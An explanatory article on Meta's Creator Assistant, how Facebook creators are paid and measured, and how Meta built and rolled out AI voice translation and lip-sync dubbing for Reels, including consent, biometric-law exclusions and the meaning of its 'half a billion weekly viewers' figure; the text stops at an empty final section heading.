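# Meta's Creator Assistant and AI-translated Reels on Facebook

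## Facebook creators, their pay and their statistics before the assistant

In June 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Creator Assistant, a chatbot that answers Facebook creators' questions about their posts and audience and suggests what to make next. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook*, also reported that over half a billion Facebook users were watching AI-translated videos every week. Judging either product requires some knowledge of how creators find viewers on Facebook, what they earn there and which statistics they see.

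A creator is a person who publishes for an audience on a platform, often for income. The word covers both comedians with millions of followers and Katie Von Slyke, a Tennessee farmer who does well with live videos of foals being born. Yair Livne, who manages Facebook's creator products at Meta, described her success to Gamble in *Facebook Launches Creator Fast Track With Guaranteed Payments & Boosted Reach*, a March 2026 newsletter on the creator business.

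### How a Reel reaches people who do not follow its maker

A Reel is a short video on Facebook or Instagram. Most people who see a Reel do not follow its creator. They see it because the recommendation system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, selected it for them.

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, sets out four steps for ranking Reels. When a user opens the app, the system first collects candidates: Reels from accounts the user follows, Reels similar to ones the user recently interacted with, and Reels from accounts that resemble those. Videos from accounts the user doesn't follow can therefore be included because of similarity alone. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to between 10 and 100 Reels, using signals such as a video's length and how well it matches the user's habits. Further models predict how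 the user would respond to each Reel, including how long they would watch and whether they would finish, like, skip or hide it. Finally, the system turns these predictions into a relevance score for each Reel and sorts the Reels by score.

This makes a creator's reach hard to predict. A Reel competes separately for each user against whatever else is in the pool, so it has no guaranteed number of viewers. Several of the predictions also use earlier viewers' behavior, including how many times they watched the Reel to the end. The first few hundred viewers, whom the creator did not choose, can therefore influence how many follow, and two Reels of similar quality could plausibly end up with very different numbers of viewers. Meta names the main predictions and signals but doesn't give their weights, and it warns that they "change frequently", so a format that worked in March may stop working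 in May even if the creator changes nothing.

### The numbers a creator sees

Views have been the main statistic on Facebook since November 2024. Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) defined a view as one playing of a video or one appearance of a photo or text post on a screen, including repeat viewings. Views replaced two older measures, plays and impressions, according to Gamble's *Facebook Follows Instagram and Moves to 'Views' as the Primary Metric*, published at the time. Oklahoma State University Extension defines reach, for organizations running Facebook pages, as the number of accounts that saw a post, so one person who watches a video five times adds five views and one to the reach.

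Suppose 900 people see a 20-second Reel, and 100 of them watch it twice in one sitting. The Reel has a reach of 900 and 1,000 views. If 500 of the views stop after four seconds and the other 500 run to the end, total watch time, which Facebook now labels Minutes Viewed, is 500 × 4 + 500 × 20 = 12,000 seconds, or 200 minutes. The average watch time is 12 seconds per view.

Retention is the share of views still running at each moment. Zoho's *Analytics for Facebook*, a help page for one of the many outside tools that display these statistics, describes a graph of this percentage over the length of the video. For this Reel, the line would stay at 100% for four seconds, then drop to 50% and stay there. Engagement means what viewers do with a post, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing. This Reel might draw 40 likes, six comments and four shares. If 12 people started following the creator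 that week and two stopped, the net gain would be ten followers. Facebook shows gains, losses and the net figure, according to VOI's *Meta Changes Monetization Requirements And Presents Many New Features On Facebook*.

The average watch time in this example is 12 seconds, although nobody stopped watching at 12 seconds. The retention graph shows that the audience was split and when half the viewers left, but not why. It would look the same whether they disliked the opening or the system had shown the Reel to people with no interest in its subject.

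### How Facebook pays, and whom

Creators have had trouble understanding their pay as well as their statistics. In the early 2020s Meta paid many of them through the Reels Play bonus scheme. Fortune (2023) interviewed six creators with at least 100,000 video views a month and found them grateful and confused. Their monthly checks ranged from nothing to $6,000. A home-renovation creator named Yodice had made $107,000 from the bonuses in the previous year, but her payments had since dropped to around $6,000 a month, and she said she was not sure why.

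Meta has since combined most of its creator payments into one program, Facebook Content Monetization. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that the program would replace Ads on Reels, In-Stream Ads (ads placed inside videos) and the Performance bonus over the following year. It pays for Reels, photos, text posts and Stories, which are short-lived posts that appear outside the main feed.

Meta bases creators' pay on what it calls qualified views. *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (Meta, 2026) lists twelve reasons a view might not qualify, the last of which is "Other". Views shorter than five seconds and repeat views in the same session earn nothing. The post must also be public, at least ten seconds long and within Meta's policies. Some reasons are administrative, such as a payout account that the creator never finished setting up. In the invented example above,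 the 500 four-second views don't qualify. If the 100 repeat views were among those that ran to the end, they don't qualify either, which leaves 400 of the 1,000 views.

Creators can also see an earnings rate, the approximate pay per 1,000 qualified views. At a hypothetical rate of $1, the example Reel would earn 40 cents. Longer watch time can raise the rate, which also varies by viewers' region. Reactions, comments and shares can increase earnings indirectly by widening a post's distribution and bringing more views. Meta also tells creators that original work is more likely to earn. It gives no figures for any of these factors, so creators whose rate falls have to guess at the cause.

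Meta's page *Facebook Content Monetization* describes the program as invite-only, with an in-app form for requesting an invitation and a plan to open enrollment "in the near future". Members must follow the company's monetization policies, but the other requirements have been unclear. Publisher in Box, which sells consulting to Facebook pages, described a new screen in *We told you this was coming*, a February 2026 issue of its trade newsletter. The screen showed some accounts how they measured up on followers, Reels activity and recent views. The same issue noted that pages with fewer than 10,000 followers, and pages with no Reels, were still getting in.

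Fans can also pay creators directly, through digital tips called Stars or through monthly subscriptions. To offer subscriptions, a video creator needs 10,000 followers or 250 returning viewers, plus either 50,000 engagements or 180,000 minutes of watch time in 60 days, according to Metricool's *How to Monetize Facebook in 2025*.

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, its highest annual figure and 35% more than the year before, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). Reels earned 60% of that, and Stories, photos and text posts earned the rest. The Reels share probably includes long videos as well as short ones, because Meta's list of paid formats groups both under that name. Gamble compared Facebook's total with the $100 billion that YouTube had paid to creators, artists and media companies over four years.

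eMarketer's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* cites a count by the Australian broadcaster ABC of around 16.2 million monetized accounts in 2025. Divided among them, $3 billion is only about $185 per account for the year. Membership also appears to have grown much faster than payouts. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* cites an analysis by the news site Rest of World, which found that Content Monetization had reached 12 million participants, up from about 2.7 million a little over a year earlier. Some of those newcomers may have moved from the older schemes, so average pay could have fallen less than the two growth rates suggest.

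An average also does not show how uneven the payments are. Meta reported that the number of creators earning more than $10,000 a year on Facebook had grown by over 30%, but did not give the number itself. Gamble took the growth as a sign that the money was not concentrated at the top, but a group can grow by 30% and still be a tiny fraction of 16 million accounts.

### Paying established creators to come over

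Many popular creators were also not posting on Facebook at all. On March 18, 2026, Meta launched Creator Fast Track, which guarantees three months of pay to people who have built an audience elsewhere. A creator with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube gets $1,000 a month, and one with over a million gets $3,000. Each must post 15 Reels a month, spread over at least ten days, which comes to about $67 or $200 per Reel regardless of views. The videos must be the creator's own work and new to Facebook, but they can already have appeared on another app. The Next Web reported that AI-generated videos were acceptable on the same terms.

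Meta's Creator Fast Track program began in the United States and Canada. Meta later extended it to Britain and Australia and added a lower tier of $100 to $450 a month for creators with 20,000 to 99,999 followers, according to its application page, *Fast track your growth*. Applicants must not have posted a Reel on Facebook in the previous six months. In November 2026 Meta expanded the program to Brazil. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook expands Creator Fast Track program to Brazil* that it requires 20 Reels a month there and pays significantly less.

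Members can also join Content Monetization immediately, and Meta promises to show their Reels to more people, so distribution depends partly on Meta's business aims as well as on what viewers like. Livne told Gamble that established creators worried about "the cold start problem", having to build a following from nothing on an unfamiliar platform, and called the guaranteed pay a "sweetener" for the first months.

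The creators may not stay. Meta used bonuses to try to attract TikTok's creators in early 2025, when a US ban on that app seemed possible. Social Media Today, a trade publication, cited a precedent from 2018, when Facebook began paying video-game streamers to leave Twitch and YouTube. They gradually returned once the payments shrank. Livne conceded that bonuses which "come and go" are not a sustainable model, but argued that Content Monetization would give people a reason to remain. Whether it does will depend partly on how quickly newcomers learn what works on Facebook, which may differ from what works on TikTok or YouTube.

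### A succession of dashboards

Facebook has released many tools for creators. In November 2017 it launched the Facebook Creator app. Huddleston (2017), in *Facebook Debuts New App for Video Makers, Similar to YouTube*, described the app as an attempt to attract YouTube's video makers. Its main features were extras for live broadcasts, such as opening and closing sequences and custom stickers. It also had a single inbox for comments and messages from Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and analytics that tracked how followers watched.

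Creator Studio came next and let users publish posts and check their results. Meta later moved its functions into Meta Business Suite, which it built for companies managing their pages and advertising. Professional Dashboard offered statistics and payment settings inside the Facebook app. The two overlapped, and when Meta made views its main statistic in 2024, it told users to look for the change in both tools (quoted in Rolling Out, 2024).

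Meta later acknowledged in *Your Creator Tools, Reimagined* (2026) that creators missed having a space of their own and that Professional Dashboard had given them and businesses the same "one-size-fits-all experience". It split the dashboard in two in mid-2026, naming the creators' half Creator Dashboard, and revived the Creator Studio name for a separate app. When the new dashboard reached the web that November, Hutchinson warned social media managers in *Meta brings its updated Creator Dashboard to the web* (2026) that they would have to learn "yet another content management tool".

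Through all these changes, the tools mostly reported results. They grew more detailed, and the earnings breakdown of March 2026 went further than most by giving a reason for each view that earned no money. But a creator could learn that 500 views were too short to earn money and still not know what to film differently. Meta's *Meet Creator Assistant* (2026), which introduced the assistant, quotes the creator Jen Hamilton describing the same trouble with analytics in general: "I don't know what to do with those numbers."

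## How Meta built automatic dubbing for Reels, 2024 to 2025

Language limits a Reel's reach, however good the video is. A plumbing tip in English is of little use to a viewer who speaks only Spanish, even if the recommendation system correctly predicts that the topic is relevant to them. Meta addresses this with AI translation, which replaces the speech in a video with a translation in an imitation of the speaker's voice. An optional lip-sync feature alters the speaker's mouth to match the new words.

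Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, previewed automatic dubbing for Reels in September 2024 at Meta Connect, the company's developer conference. Engadget's *Meta's AI voice translation feature rolls out globally* (2025) called the demonstration clip eerily accurate. *Zuckerberg Launches AI Dubbing and Speech Translation at Meta Developer Conference*, from the translation trade publication Slator, quotes a press release about the "small tests on Instagram and Facebook" that followed, with some creators from Latin America and the United States, in English and Spanish. Meta's conference recap (2024) mentioned only a small group of creators on Instagram, so Facebook's part in the test may have been minor at first.

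Meta's engineers then explained the system in two conference talks. Sravan Rekula, Jordi Cenzano and Amisha Jaiswal gave the first at a Meta conference on video engineering on November 20, 2024, according to the conference program, @Scale (2024). Cenzano gave the second in March 2025. ZenML, a company that makes tools for running AI models, summarized the first talk in *Building a Production AI Translation and Lip-Sync System at Scale*. A developer's blog post, ikyle.me's *Instagram Video Translation System Overview Talk by Meta*, summarizes the second. Both talks describe the design before its general release, and Meta has changed it since.

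### From upload to translation

Suppose a plumber uploads a 40-second Reel in English, filmed in a kitchen with a fan humming. Facebook stores the file and puts a translation request in a queue. A worker program takes the request, downloads the video and decodes its compressed audio into raw sound samples. More than ten AI models then process the Reel in turn.

The first checks determine whether the video is worth trying to dub. One identifies the language, and another tests whether the audio contains a significant amount of speech. In late 2024, a request to dub from English to Spanish passed, but one from English to Hindi failed because the system did not yet support Hindi.

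Next, the system separates the plumber's voice from the sound of the fan. Meta had trained its translation model on clean recordings, and the model did badly with noise. The system saves the background sound and adds it back at the end.

The model also worked best on short clips, about 10 to 15 seconds long according to ikyle.me, so the system has to cut the speech into pieces. A cut in the wrong place can change the meaning. If the plumber says "Don't open the valve until the water is off" and the cut falls after "valve", the first piece becomes an instruction never to open it. To avoid this, the system combines two signals to decide where to cut. Speech recognition produces a rough transcript with punctuation, which shows where sentences end, and a second tool detects pauses in the voice.

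### How Seamless translates a voice

Seamless, a family of speech models that Meta released in November 2023, did the translation. Many dubbing systems instead use a chain of separate programs. *Generative AI for Video Translation* (2025), a paper on dubbing video calls, describes the usual four steps: speech recognition, text translation, speech synthesis and lip-sync. In its simplest form, such a chain loses all information about the speaker's voice at the first step, because a transcript does not record how somebody sounded.

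*Seamless* (Barrault, Chung et al., 2023) describes an approach that keeps the original sound available. An encoder, which Meta first trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabeled audio, turns the speech into a sequence of numbers. One part of the model uses these numbers to predict the words of the translation. Another part converts the words into "units", learned symbols that each stand for a tiny slice of sound, and predicts them all at once instead of one by one. A final component turns the units into speech. Seamless still produces text along the way, but within one system.

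A version called SeamlessExpressive adds a compact set of numbers, computed from the original recording, that describes the speaker's voice and delivery. The model uses these numbers when generating the new speech. The aim is to keep vocal style, meaning what makes the voice recognizable as that person's, and prosody, meaning rhythm, stress and tone. The model is also meant to carry over speaking rate and pauses, which Barrault and colleagues say earlier work had neglected, so if the plumber slows down for a warning, the Spanish version should slow down too.

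It is not entirely clear which version of Seamless Meta put into Reels. ikyle.me and TechRadar's *Universal translators are tantalizing close* both name SeamlessM4T, the base model, which handles nearly 100 languages. But ZenML describes a Seamless model that supported six languages and preserved emotion and tone. That fits SeamlessExpressive, which worked between English and five other languages. Hindi arrived in Reels in October 2025, so by then Meta must have extended that model or added another.

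Interviews by Barrault and colleagues offer some support for imitating a speaker's voice in translation. They spoke with 34 immigrants in the United States who spoke Mandarin or Spanish and had limited English. Of these, 29 wanted future translation tools to preserve a speaker's voice and delivery. One worried that a listener would take a sarcastic remark literally. But the participants were mostly thinking of conversations in which they were speaking. When they watched news or television, 26 of the 34 translated the subtitles rather than the speech. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that speakers want to sound like themselves, but weaker evidence that viewers of a how-to video care about hearing the speaker's own voice.

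### Fitting the words to the time

A translation rarely lasts exactly as long as the original. The engineers gave the example of "I am going to the store", which has six words in English but four in Spanish ("voy a la tienda").

Suppose the English sentence takes 1.8 seconds and the Spanish one 1.4. Without adjustment, the Spanish voice would stop 0.4 seconds before the speaker's mouth did. One such gap might be tolerable, but if the software joined the translated sentences end to end, the gaps would add up. After nine such sentences, the tenth would begin 3.6 seconds early, and the plumber would be naming the washer while still holding up the wrench.

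Meta's system avoids this by aligning each segment with the original and time-stretching it, which changes the length of a recording without changing its pitch. To fill the slot completely, the 1.4 seconds of Spanish must be stretched to 1.8 seconds, a factor of about 1.29. The voice would then run at 78% of its natural speed, slowing the five syllables of "Voy a la tienda" from 3.6 a second to 2.8.

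That may already sound sluggish. ZenML reports that Meta designed the algorithm to keep speech from sounding rushed or unnaturally slow, which presumably means the fit is sometimes imperfect. If the limit were 15% (an invented figure), the sentence would last 1.61 seconds, followed by 0.19 seconds of silence. Long translations are harder to fit. A Spanish version lasting 2.3 seconds would have to run 28% faster, and with the same invented limit it would still take 2 seconds and run into the next pause. The algorithm can only adjust an existing translation and cannot obtain a shorter wording.

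The software then joins the segments, mixes the hum of the fan back in and compresses the audio again. If the dub doesn't use lip-sync, the software then adds the new soundtrack to the original video, and the dub is nearly finished.

### Changing the mouth

In film dubbing, translators choose words that match the actor's lip movements, sometimes sacrificing accuracy. Meta wanted to translate videos within minutes and at enormous scale, so it changed the speaker's lip movements instead. Its system takes the clean translated speech and the original frames and generates new frames in which the mouth matches the speech. To do this, it refines a general model with a single round of training for each speaker and language.

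This was hard to run outside the laboratory. To protect picture quality, the engineers passed uncompressed frames from one model to the next. At full high definition and 30 frames a second, the plumber's 40-second video would take up around 7.5 gigabytes, so the engineers had to build a way to stream frames between machines without running out of memory or overloading a shared network. The videos were also a problem, because the original model had learned from short, clean samples and real Reels vary in length, editing, skin tone and facial features. An abstract for another Meta talk, published by the software company Momento, lists partly covered faces, faces at extreme angles, echo, background noise and multiple speakers among the difficult cases.

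### Checks, marks and delivery

The system also checks for toxicity that the translation introduced. Speech models sometimes produce an insult or obscenity that nobody said, which is worse than an ordinary error because it comes out in the creator's own voice. A filter compares the toxicity of the input and output, so it presumably allows swearing that was in the original. Meta's *Seamless Communication* describes what is probably the same method, which reduces these errors during translation and needs no retraining.

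Meta added a visible watermark to show viewers that AI had altered the video, and an invisible one for software to detect. It also attached provenance metadata, a record of AI changes, to the file. This was meant to protect against manipulation after the video left Meta's apps. Creators could choose to review and approve the dub before anyone else saw it.

Facebook then chose which version to play based on the phone's language setting, so a phone set to English got the original and one set to Spanish got the dub. Viewers did not have to ask for a translation, so later counts of people who watched one can include people who never requested it.

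### What the early results measured

The engineers reported that the system successfully processed 90% of the media that creators submitted. This figure measures how often the system produced a dub, regardless of the quality of the Spanish. The rate for all Reels would almost certainly have been lower. Only a limited group of creators had access, and in the same talk, the engineers said that most uploaded Reels contain music but listed support for music tracks and multiple speakers as future work. They also said that the dubs had meaningfully increased impressions, but they gave no number.

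Quality was much harder to measure. A dub can have at least four faults: wrong words, flat delivery, a voice unlike the speaker's, or lips out of sync with the audio. Automatic scores exist for all of these. Some compare the output with a reference, such as a human translation, and others don't need one. According to ZenML, both kinds agreed poorly with human perception.

Barrault and colleagues used several scores, including BLEU, a long-established one that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "I am going to the store", then "I'm off to the shop" gets little credit, although most listeners would accept it. BLEU also doesn't measure delivery, so a sentence that matches the reference scores perfectly even when spoken in a monotone.

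Another problem with lip-sync scores is that a generated mouth can score higher than a real one, presumably because it moves in the clear, regular way that the scores reward. In *VidDub*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several lip-sync programs with a common measure of how well a mouth matches the sound. Unedited footage with its own soundtrack scored 8.7. The same footage scored 10.4 after a slow, 48-step version of the researchers' own program regenerated the mouths to the same soundtrack. An older program, Wav2Lip, also scored higher than the newer MuseTalk when both had to fit new speech, although its picture quality was about three times worse on a small sample.

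Meta therefore relied on people to rate the dubs. Ratings vary from person to person, so the engineers used statistical methods to remove bias and noise before comparing versions of the system. Specialists then studied the ratings and suggested what to fix. The engineers acknowledged that this process was slow and hard to scale, and called measuring quality "a huge challenge and an open research problem". Meta published no figure from this work for how often a translated Reel gets the original meaning wrong.

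### The release of August 2025

Meta opened the feature to creators generally on August 19, 2025, for translation between English and Spanish. It was free to Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers and to all public Instagram accounts, wherever Meta AI was available, with some exceptions (Meta, 2025, *Expanding Meta AI Translations for Creators on Facebook and Instagram*). Meta added more languages starting in October.

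Before publishing a Reel, the creator can turn on translation and, separately, lip-sync. Creators can also choose to review the dub before it is published. They then get a notification when it is ready and can approve or reject it without affecting the original Reel. 9to5Mac's *Facebook and Instagram now offer AI-powered dubbing for video creators* (2025) adds that creators can remove only the lip-sync, delete the translation or report errors in it. After publication, creators can see views broken down by language.

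When reviewing a dub, a creator who speaks no Spanish can tell whether the voice sounds familiar and the mouth looks natural, but not whether the valve instruction was translated correctly. Bilingual viewers are best placed to notice a bad translation, but they would have to know the original to be sure.

Meta tells creators to face the camera, speak clearly, keep their hands away from their mouths and avoid loud music, advice that reflects the limits its engineers had described. By then, Facebook's version could handle two speakers if they did not talk over each other. Meta was still asking Instagram creators for one speaker that autumn, according to its *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences*. Creators with a Facebook Page who already paid for professional dubbing could upload up to 20 of their own soundtracks per Reel instead of using the AI.

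When creators opt in to translation, viewers see the Reel dubbed in their preferred language, with the label "Translated with Meta AI". Viewers can opt out by selecting "Don't translate" in a menu on the Reel, which brings back the original speech, according to *Discover Reels From Around the World With Meta AI Translation* (Meta, 2025).

### Consent, and where Meta withheld the feature

Consent to voice imitation is fairly simple when a creator appears alone, because the creator turns the feature on, can preview the result and can delete it. Facebook's tool translates up to two speakers, but the creator controls the settings, and Meta describes no step at which the second person agrees to have their voice imitated. A customer who chats with a plumber for ten seconds in a reel could have their voice dubbed into Spanish without ever hearing of the feature.

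The law may also explain some of the gaps in availability. At launch Meta excluded the European Union, Britain, South Korea, Brazil, Australia, Nigeria, Turkey, South Africa, Texas and Illinois, according to a list quoted by 9to5Mac. The list doesn't include reasons, and the reasons probably vary. But Texas and Illinois, the only American states on it, both have strict laws on biometric identifiers, which are bodily measurements that can identify a person.

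The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Texas's law, section 503.001 of its Business and Commerce Code, covers the same two identifiers and also requires notice and consent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta has settled claims under both laws, paying $650 million in an Illinois case over face recognition in photos and agreeing in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion in a similar one.

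Software that imitates a voice has to extract a description of it, and lip-sync software has to track the shape of a face. It is debatable whether either counts as a biometric identifier under these laws, because a description good enough to copy a voice may not be used to identify the speaker. Given its history, Meta might still prefer to avoid a court case over the question.

Meta did not exclude Tennessee, although the state's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people against unauthorized imitations of their voices. Such a law is only a small obstacle because a creator who switches on the tool has authorized the imitation. Laws that require a particular form of notice and consent before any data is collected are a bigger obstacle, especially when a video includes guests. This suggests, but does not confirm, that Meta was more concerned about collecting voice and face data than about cloning itself.

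The explanation has become weaker for Texas, which began exempting much AI development from its biometric law in January 2026. Both states were still on the list that July, along with South Korea, Australia, Turkey, South Africa and Nigeria, according to Metricool's *Meta Expands AI Voice Translation for Reels to 5 New Languages*. The European Union, Britain and Brazil were no longer on it. South Korea remained even though Instagram had just added Korean to its translation languages.

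### Newer methods, inside and outside Meta

Later research has worked on the weak points of the 2024 design. For timing, the main approach is to write a translation that fits the original timing, so the dubbed speech doesn't need much stretching afterwards. *X-Dubbing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first measures when the original speaker talks and pauses. Its translation model uses these timings and the original speech to write a script with pause markers in matching places. A second model speaks the script in the original voice, at exactly the original length, while following the speaker's mouth movements in the video.

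To train the translator, the researchers needed to estimate how long a given translation would take to say. They count syllables and allow for the fact that some languages are spoken faster than others:

expected duration = original duration × (translated syllables ÷ typical rate in the new language) ÷ (original syllables ÷ typical rate in the old one)

In a hypothetical example, a French sentence has 21 syllables and lasts 3 seconds, and its English translation has 12 syllables. If French speakers typically speak 7 syllables a second and English speakers 6, the English should take 3 × (12 ÷ 6) ÷ (21 ÷ 7) = 2 seconds. That is one second shorter than the original, so a longer translation would fit better.

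The translator is then trained on its own output. It writes several candidate translations, the voice model speaks each one, and automatic measures rate the pace, the accuracy and the match with the lips. Candidates with the wrong number of pauses are discarded. One translation ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so the model cannot learn to improve the fit by translating less accurately. Choi and colleagues report better results than recent rivals, but they tested only French to English, and they trained the model with the kind of automatic score that Meta's engineers had learned to distrust.

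X-Dubbing also leaves the picture untouched, so a platform can store one video with many soundtracks, whereas lip-sync requires a separate video for each language.

Training a model to change a speaker's mouth is difficult because there are hardly any ideal examples, which would be pairs of videos in which the same person, in the same pose and light, says two different things. Most developers therefore train a model to reproduce a video from its own soundtrack, which teaches it to restore the original mouth movements that dubbing has to replace. Liu and colleagues add examples that pair a video with someone else's speech. For those examples, they stop penalizing the model for changing the mouth and judge that area only by how well it matches the new sound, while still requiring the rest of the picture to stay the same. This raised the lip-sync score by 0.83 on new speech. They also cut the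 number of steps needed to generate a video from 48 to two, which matters for dubbing at Meta's scale.

People want a dubbed voice to sound like both the original speaker and a native speaker of the new language, but these goals can conflict. On December 11, 2025, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced a partnership with Meta that began with dubbing Instagram Reels, according to Slator's *ElevenLabs Wins Meta as Key Account*. Pakkala and Sklar, in *ElevenLabs is partnering with Meta to power expressive, scalable audio*, mention "dubbing Reels in local languages" without saying whether that includes Facebook Reels. In a talk for Meta's product conference in October 2026, Shaheen Lavie-Rouse of ElevenLabs said the work had shown that the more closely a dub preserved a speaker's own voice, the less it sounded like a native speaker of the new language. An English speaker's pronunciation apparently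 carries over with the voice, so the Spanish dub may have an accent. In response, ElevenLabs added a control for the strength of the cloning. The best setting is partly a matter of taste, and a creator's existing fans may well prefer a different one from viewers who have never heard the original voice.

Meta's own system had also changed by then. @Scale's program for the same conference lists a talk by Meta's Esra Cansizoglu on "streaming speech translation", which the abstract says improves both accuracy and speed. Streaming models begin translating before the speaker has finished, whereas the 2024 system first split the recording at the ends of sentences. Her talk also covered distribution. A new Spanish dub has no record of how Spanish speakers respond to it, so the recommendation system has little basis for choosing it. Meta addresses this at the stage where the system collects candidates,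 presumably by showing new dubs to some viewers to build up a record.

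## How translated videos reached half a billion weekly viewers, 2025 to 2026

In April 2026, eight months after opening automatic dubbing to creators, Meta told investors that more than half a billion people on Facebook were watching AI-translated videos every week. Most of this growth probably came from Meta's continued addition of languages and from its recommendation system, which could show a dubbed Reel to people who had never asked for a translation.

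### From two languages to eighteen

The tool began with English and Spanish. Meta added Hindi and Portuguese in October 2025, telling creators in *Translate, Dub, and Lip Sync Your Reels Between Hindi and English* (2025) that translation would help them reach "some of our largest Reels markets". In January 2026 it added Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada, which made six of the tool's nine languages Indian. The marketing agency Avenue Z dates the announcement of the five new languages to January 16, and Aliyeva's *Meta AI adds real-time Reels translation* (2026) reported five days later that they were available.

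Each new language adds more than one possible translation direction. Two languages allow two, English to Spanish and Spanish to English. If the tool can dub every language into every other, four languages allow 12 and nine allow 72. The tool does not seem to require English as the source or target language, since an image of the Reels menu that Avenue Z published shows a Spanish video available in English, Portuguese and Hindi.

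In June 2026 Meta said it would "soon" add five more translation languages to Facebook: Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese. The Next Web's *Meta launches Creator Assistant AI for Facebook creators* (2026) reported nine working languages at that point.

The next confirmed additions came on July 14, when Meta added French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean on Instagram. Only French had also been in the June group, and Meta listed the same nine existing languages as before. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations*, noticed that Meta's totals did not agree. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the app supported 14 languages, while a Meta press release put the number at 18.

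The higher number probably covers Facebook as well as Instagram. Nine languages plus Instagram's five make 14, and the four that appeared only in the June plan (Arabic, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese) bring the total to 18. If the count does include Facebook, the June languages had arrived there by mid-July. But Meta may also have counted languages it had announced but not yet released. Thai, at least, does not seem to have reached Instagram. Fernandez (2026) wrote in *Instagram adds five languages to Reels AI translation* on July 16 that Meta had not named it among the app's languages.

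| When | Languages added | App |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | English, Spanish | Facebook and Instagram |
| October 2025 | Hindi, Portuguese | Facebook and Instagram |
| January 2026 | Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Kannada | Facebook and Instagram |
| Probably by mid-July 2026 | Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai, Vietnamese | Facebook |
| July 14, 2026 | French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean | Instagram |

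The half-billion figure predates the last two rows. Meta reached that audience with nine languages, so much of it was probably in India and Latin America, although the company gave no breakdown by country.

### Three statements about the audience

Meta described the audience for translated videos three times in the first half of 2026, in slightly different terms each time.

| Date | Apps | Audience |
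|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Not specified | "Hundreds of millions" a day |
| April 29 | Facebook and Instagram, counted separately | Over half a billion a week on each |
| June | Facebook | Over half a billion a week |

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, made both statements to investors. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) records the first, and MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) quotes her in the second as saying "over half a billion users on each of Facebook and Instagram". The June announcement reached a much wider public, but it repeated the Facebook figure from about five weeks earlier, so it is not evidence that the audience grew in between.

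Meta did not update the number that summer. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on July 29, covers recommendations at length but contains no figure for translated videos. Meta's (2026) third-quarter financial highlights do not include one either.

It is also impossible to calculate how much the audience grew between January and April, because Li reported daily viewers in January and weekly viewers in April. A weekly count is larger than a daily one unless the same people watch every day. Suppose 150 million people a day watch a translated video on Facebook, and each watches on an average of 2.1 days a week. The weekly audience is then 150 million × 7 ÷ 2.1, or 500 million people. If Instagram had the same numbers, the two apps together would have up to 300 million viewers a day, which already fits Li's description in January. The audience may well have grown,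 but both statements would be true even if it had not.

The two April figures also can't be added to get a billion people, because many people use both apps, and anyone who watched translated videos on both would count twice.

### How large a share of Facebook this is

Facebook has more than 2 billion daily users, according to both the January and July calls. It must have at least as many weekly users, so half a billion viewers is at most about a quarter of them. Weekly users can't outnumber monthly users, which Meta last reported at 3.07 billion for December 2023. If that number has not changed much, half a billion is at least about 16% of weekly users.

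A small amount of dubbing could reach between a sixth and a quarter of Facebook's weekly users. Suppose each user sees 200 Reels a week, and one Reel in every 700, scattered at random, is dubbed. The chance that a user sees no dubbed Reels is (699/700)^200, or about 75%, so about 25% of users would see at least one. If a single video is enough to count someone as a weekly viewer, all of that 25% would qualify, even though 99.9% of the Reels users see would be in their original language. With one dubbed Reel in every 100, 87% of users would qualify.

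Some viewers see far more dubbed Reels than others. A Kannada speaker has far fewer Reels to choose from in their own language than an English speaker, and might see dozens of dubs in a day. The half billion weekly viewers could therefore include many people who watch translated videos for hours. It could also be that some watch heavily while most see dubs only briefly. Meta has not published anything that would show how many viewers fall into each group.

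### What counts as watching a translated video

The Next Web pointed out in June that Meta had not disclosed how it measures the figure or what it counts as a view. Such details could change the number considerably.

The number of weekly viewers depends partly on how long a person has to watch to be counted. Reels play automatically as people scroll, so if Meta applies Facebook's ordinary definition of a view, someone who swipes past a dubbed Reel after one second is a weekly viewer. The five-second minimum Meta uses for creators' pay would exclude that person.

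It is also unclear whether the April figure includes videos with only translated captions. In January Li spoke of "AI dubbing" and, in the next sentence, of people watching "AI translated videos", as though the two meant the same thing. In April she spoke of "auto-translating and dubbing", which could include videos with translated text and their original sound. Meta had been working on such features. In October 2025 it told Instagram creators that they would soon be able to translate the text and caption stickers on their Reels automatically. Hutchinson (2026) reported in July, in *Edits app gets auto-translated bilingual captions*, that Meta's video-editing app, Edits, had also gained translated captions. This feature came too late to affect the April figure, but it would matter for any later one.

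The apps play dubs by default, so the viewer count can include people who did not choose to watch a translation. Many Facebook users speak several languages. Someone in Chennai who speaks Tamil at home but keeps her phone in English could get a Tamil comedian dubbed into English, and she would count as a viewer even though she did not need the translation. Someone who watches one dub, dislikes it and turns the feature off has also watched an AI-translated video that week.

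Li's explanation in April was that translation let Meta "unlock more inventory", meaning that it gave the recommendation system more videos to choose from for each person. The weekly figure therefore partly measures how often Meta's software selects dubbed videos, and is weaker evidence of how much people want them.

### Time watched and time added

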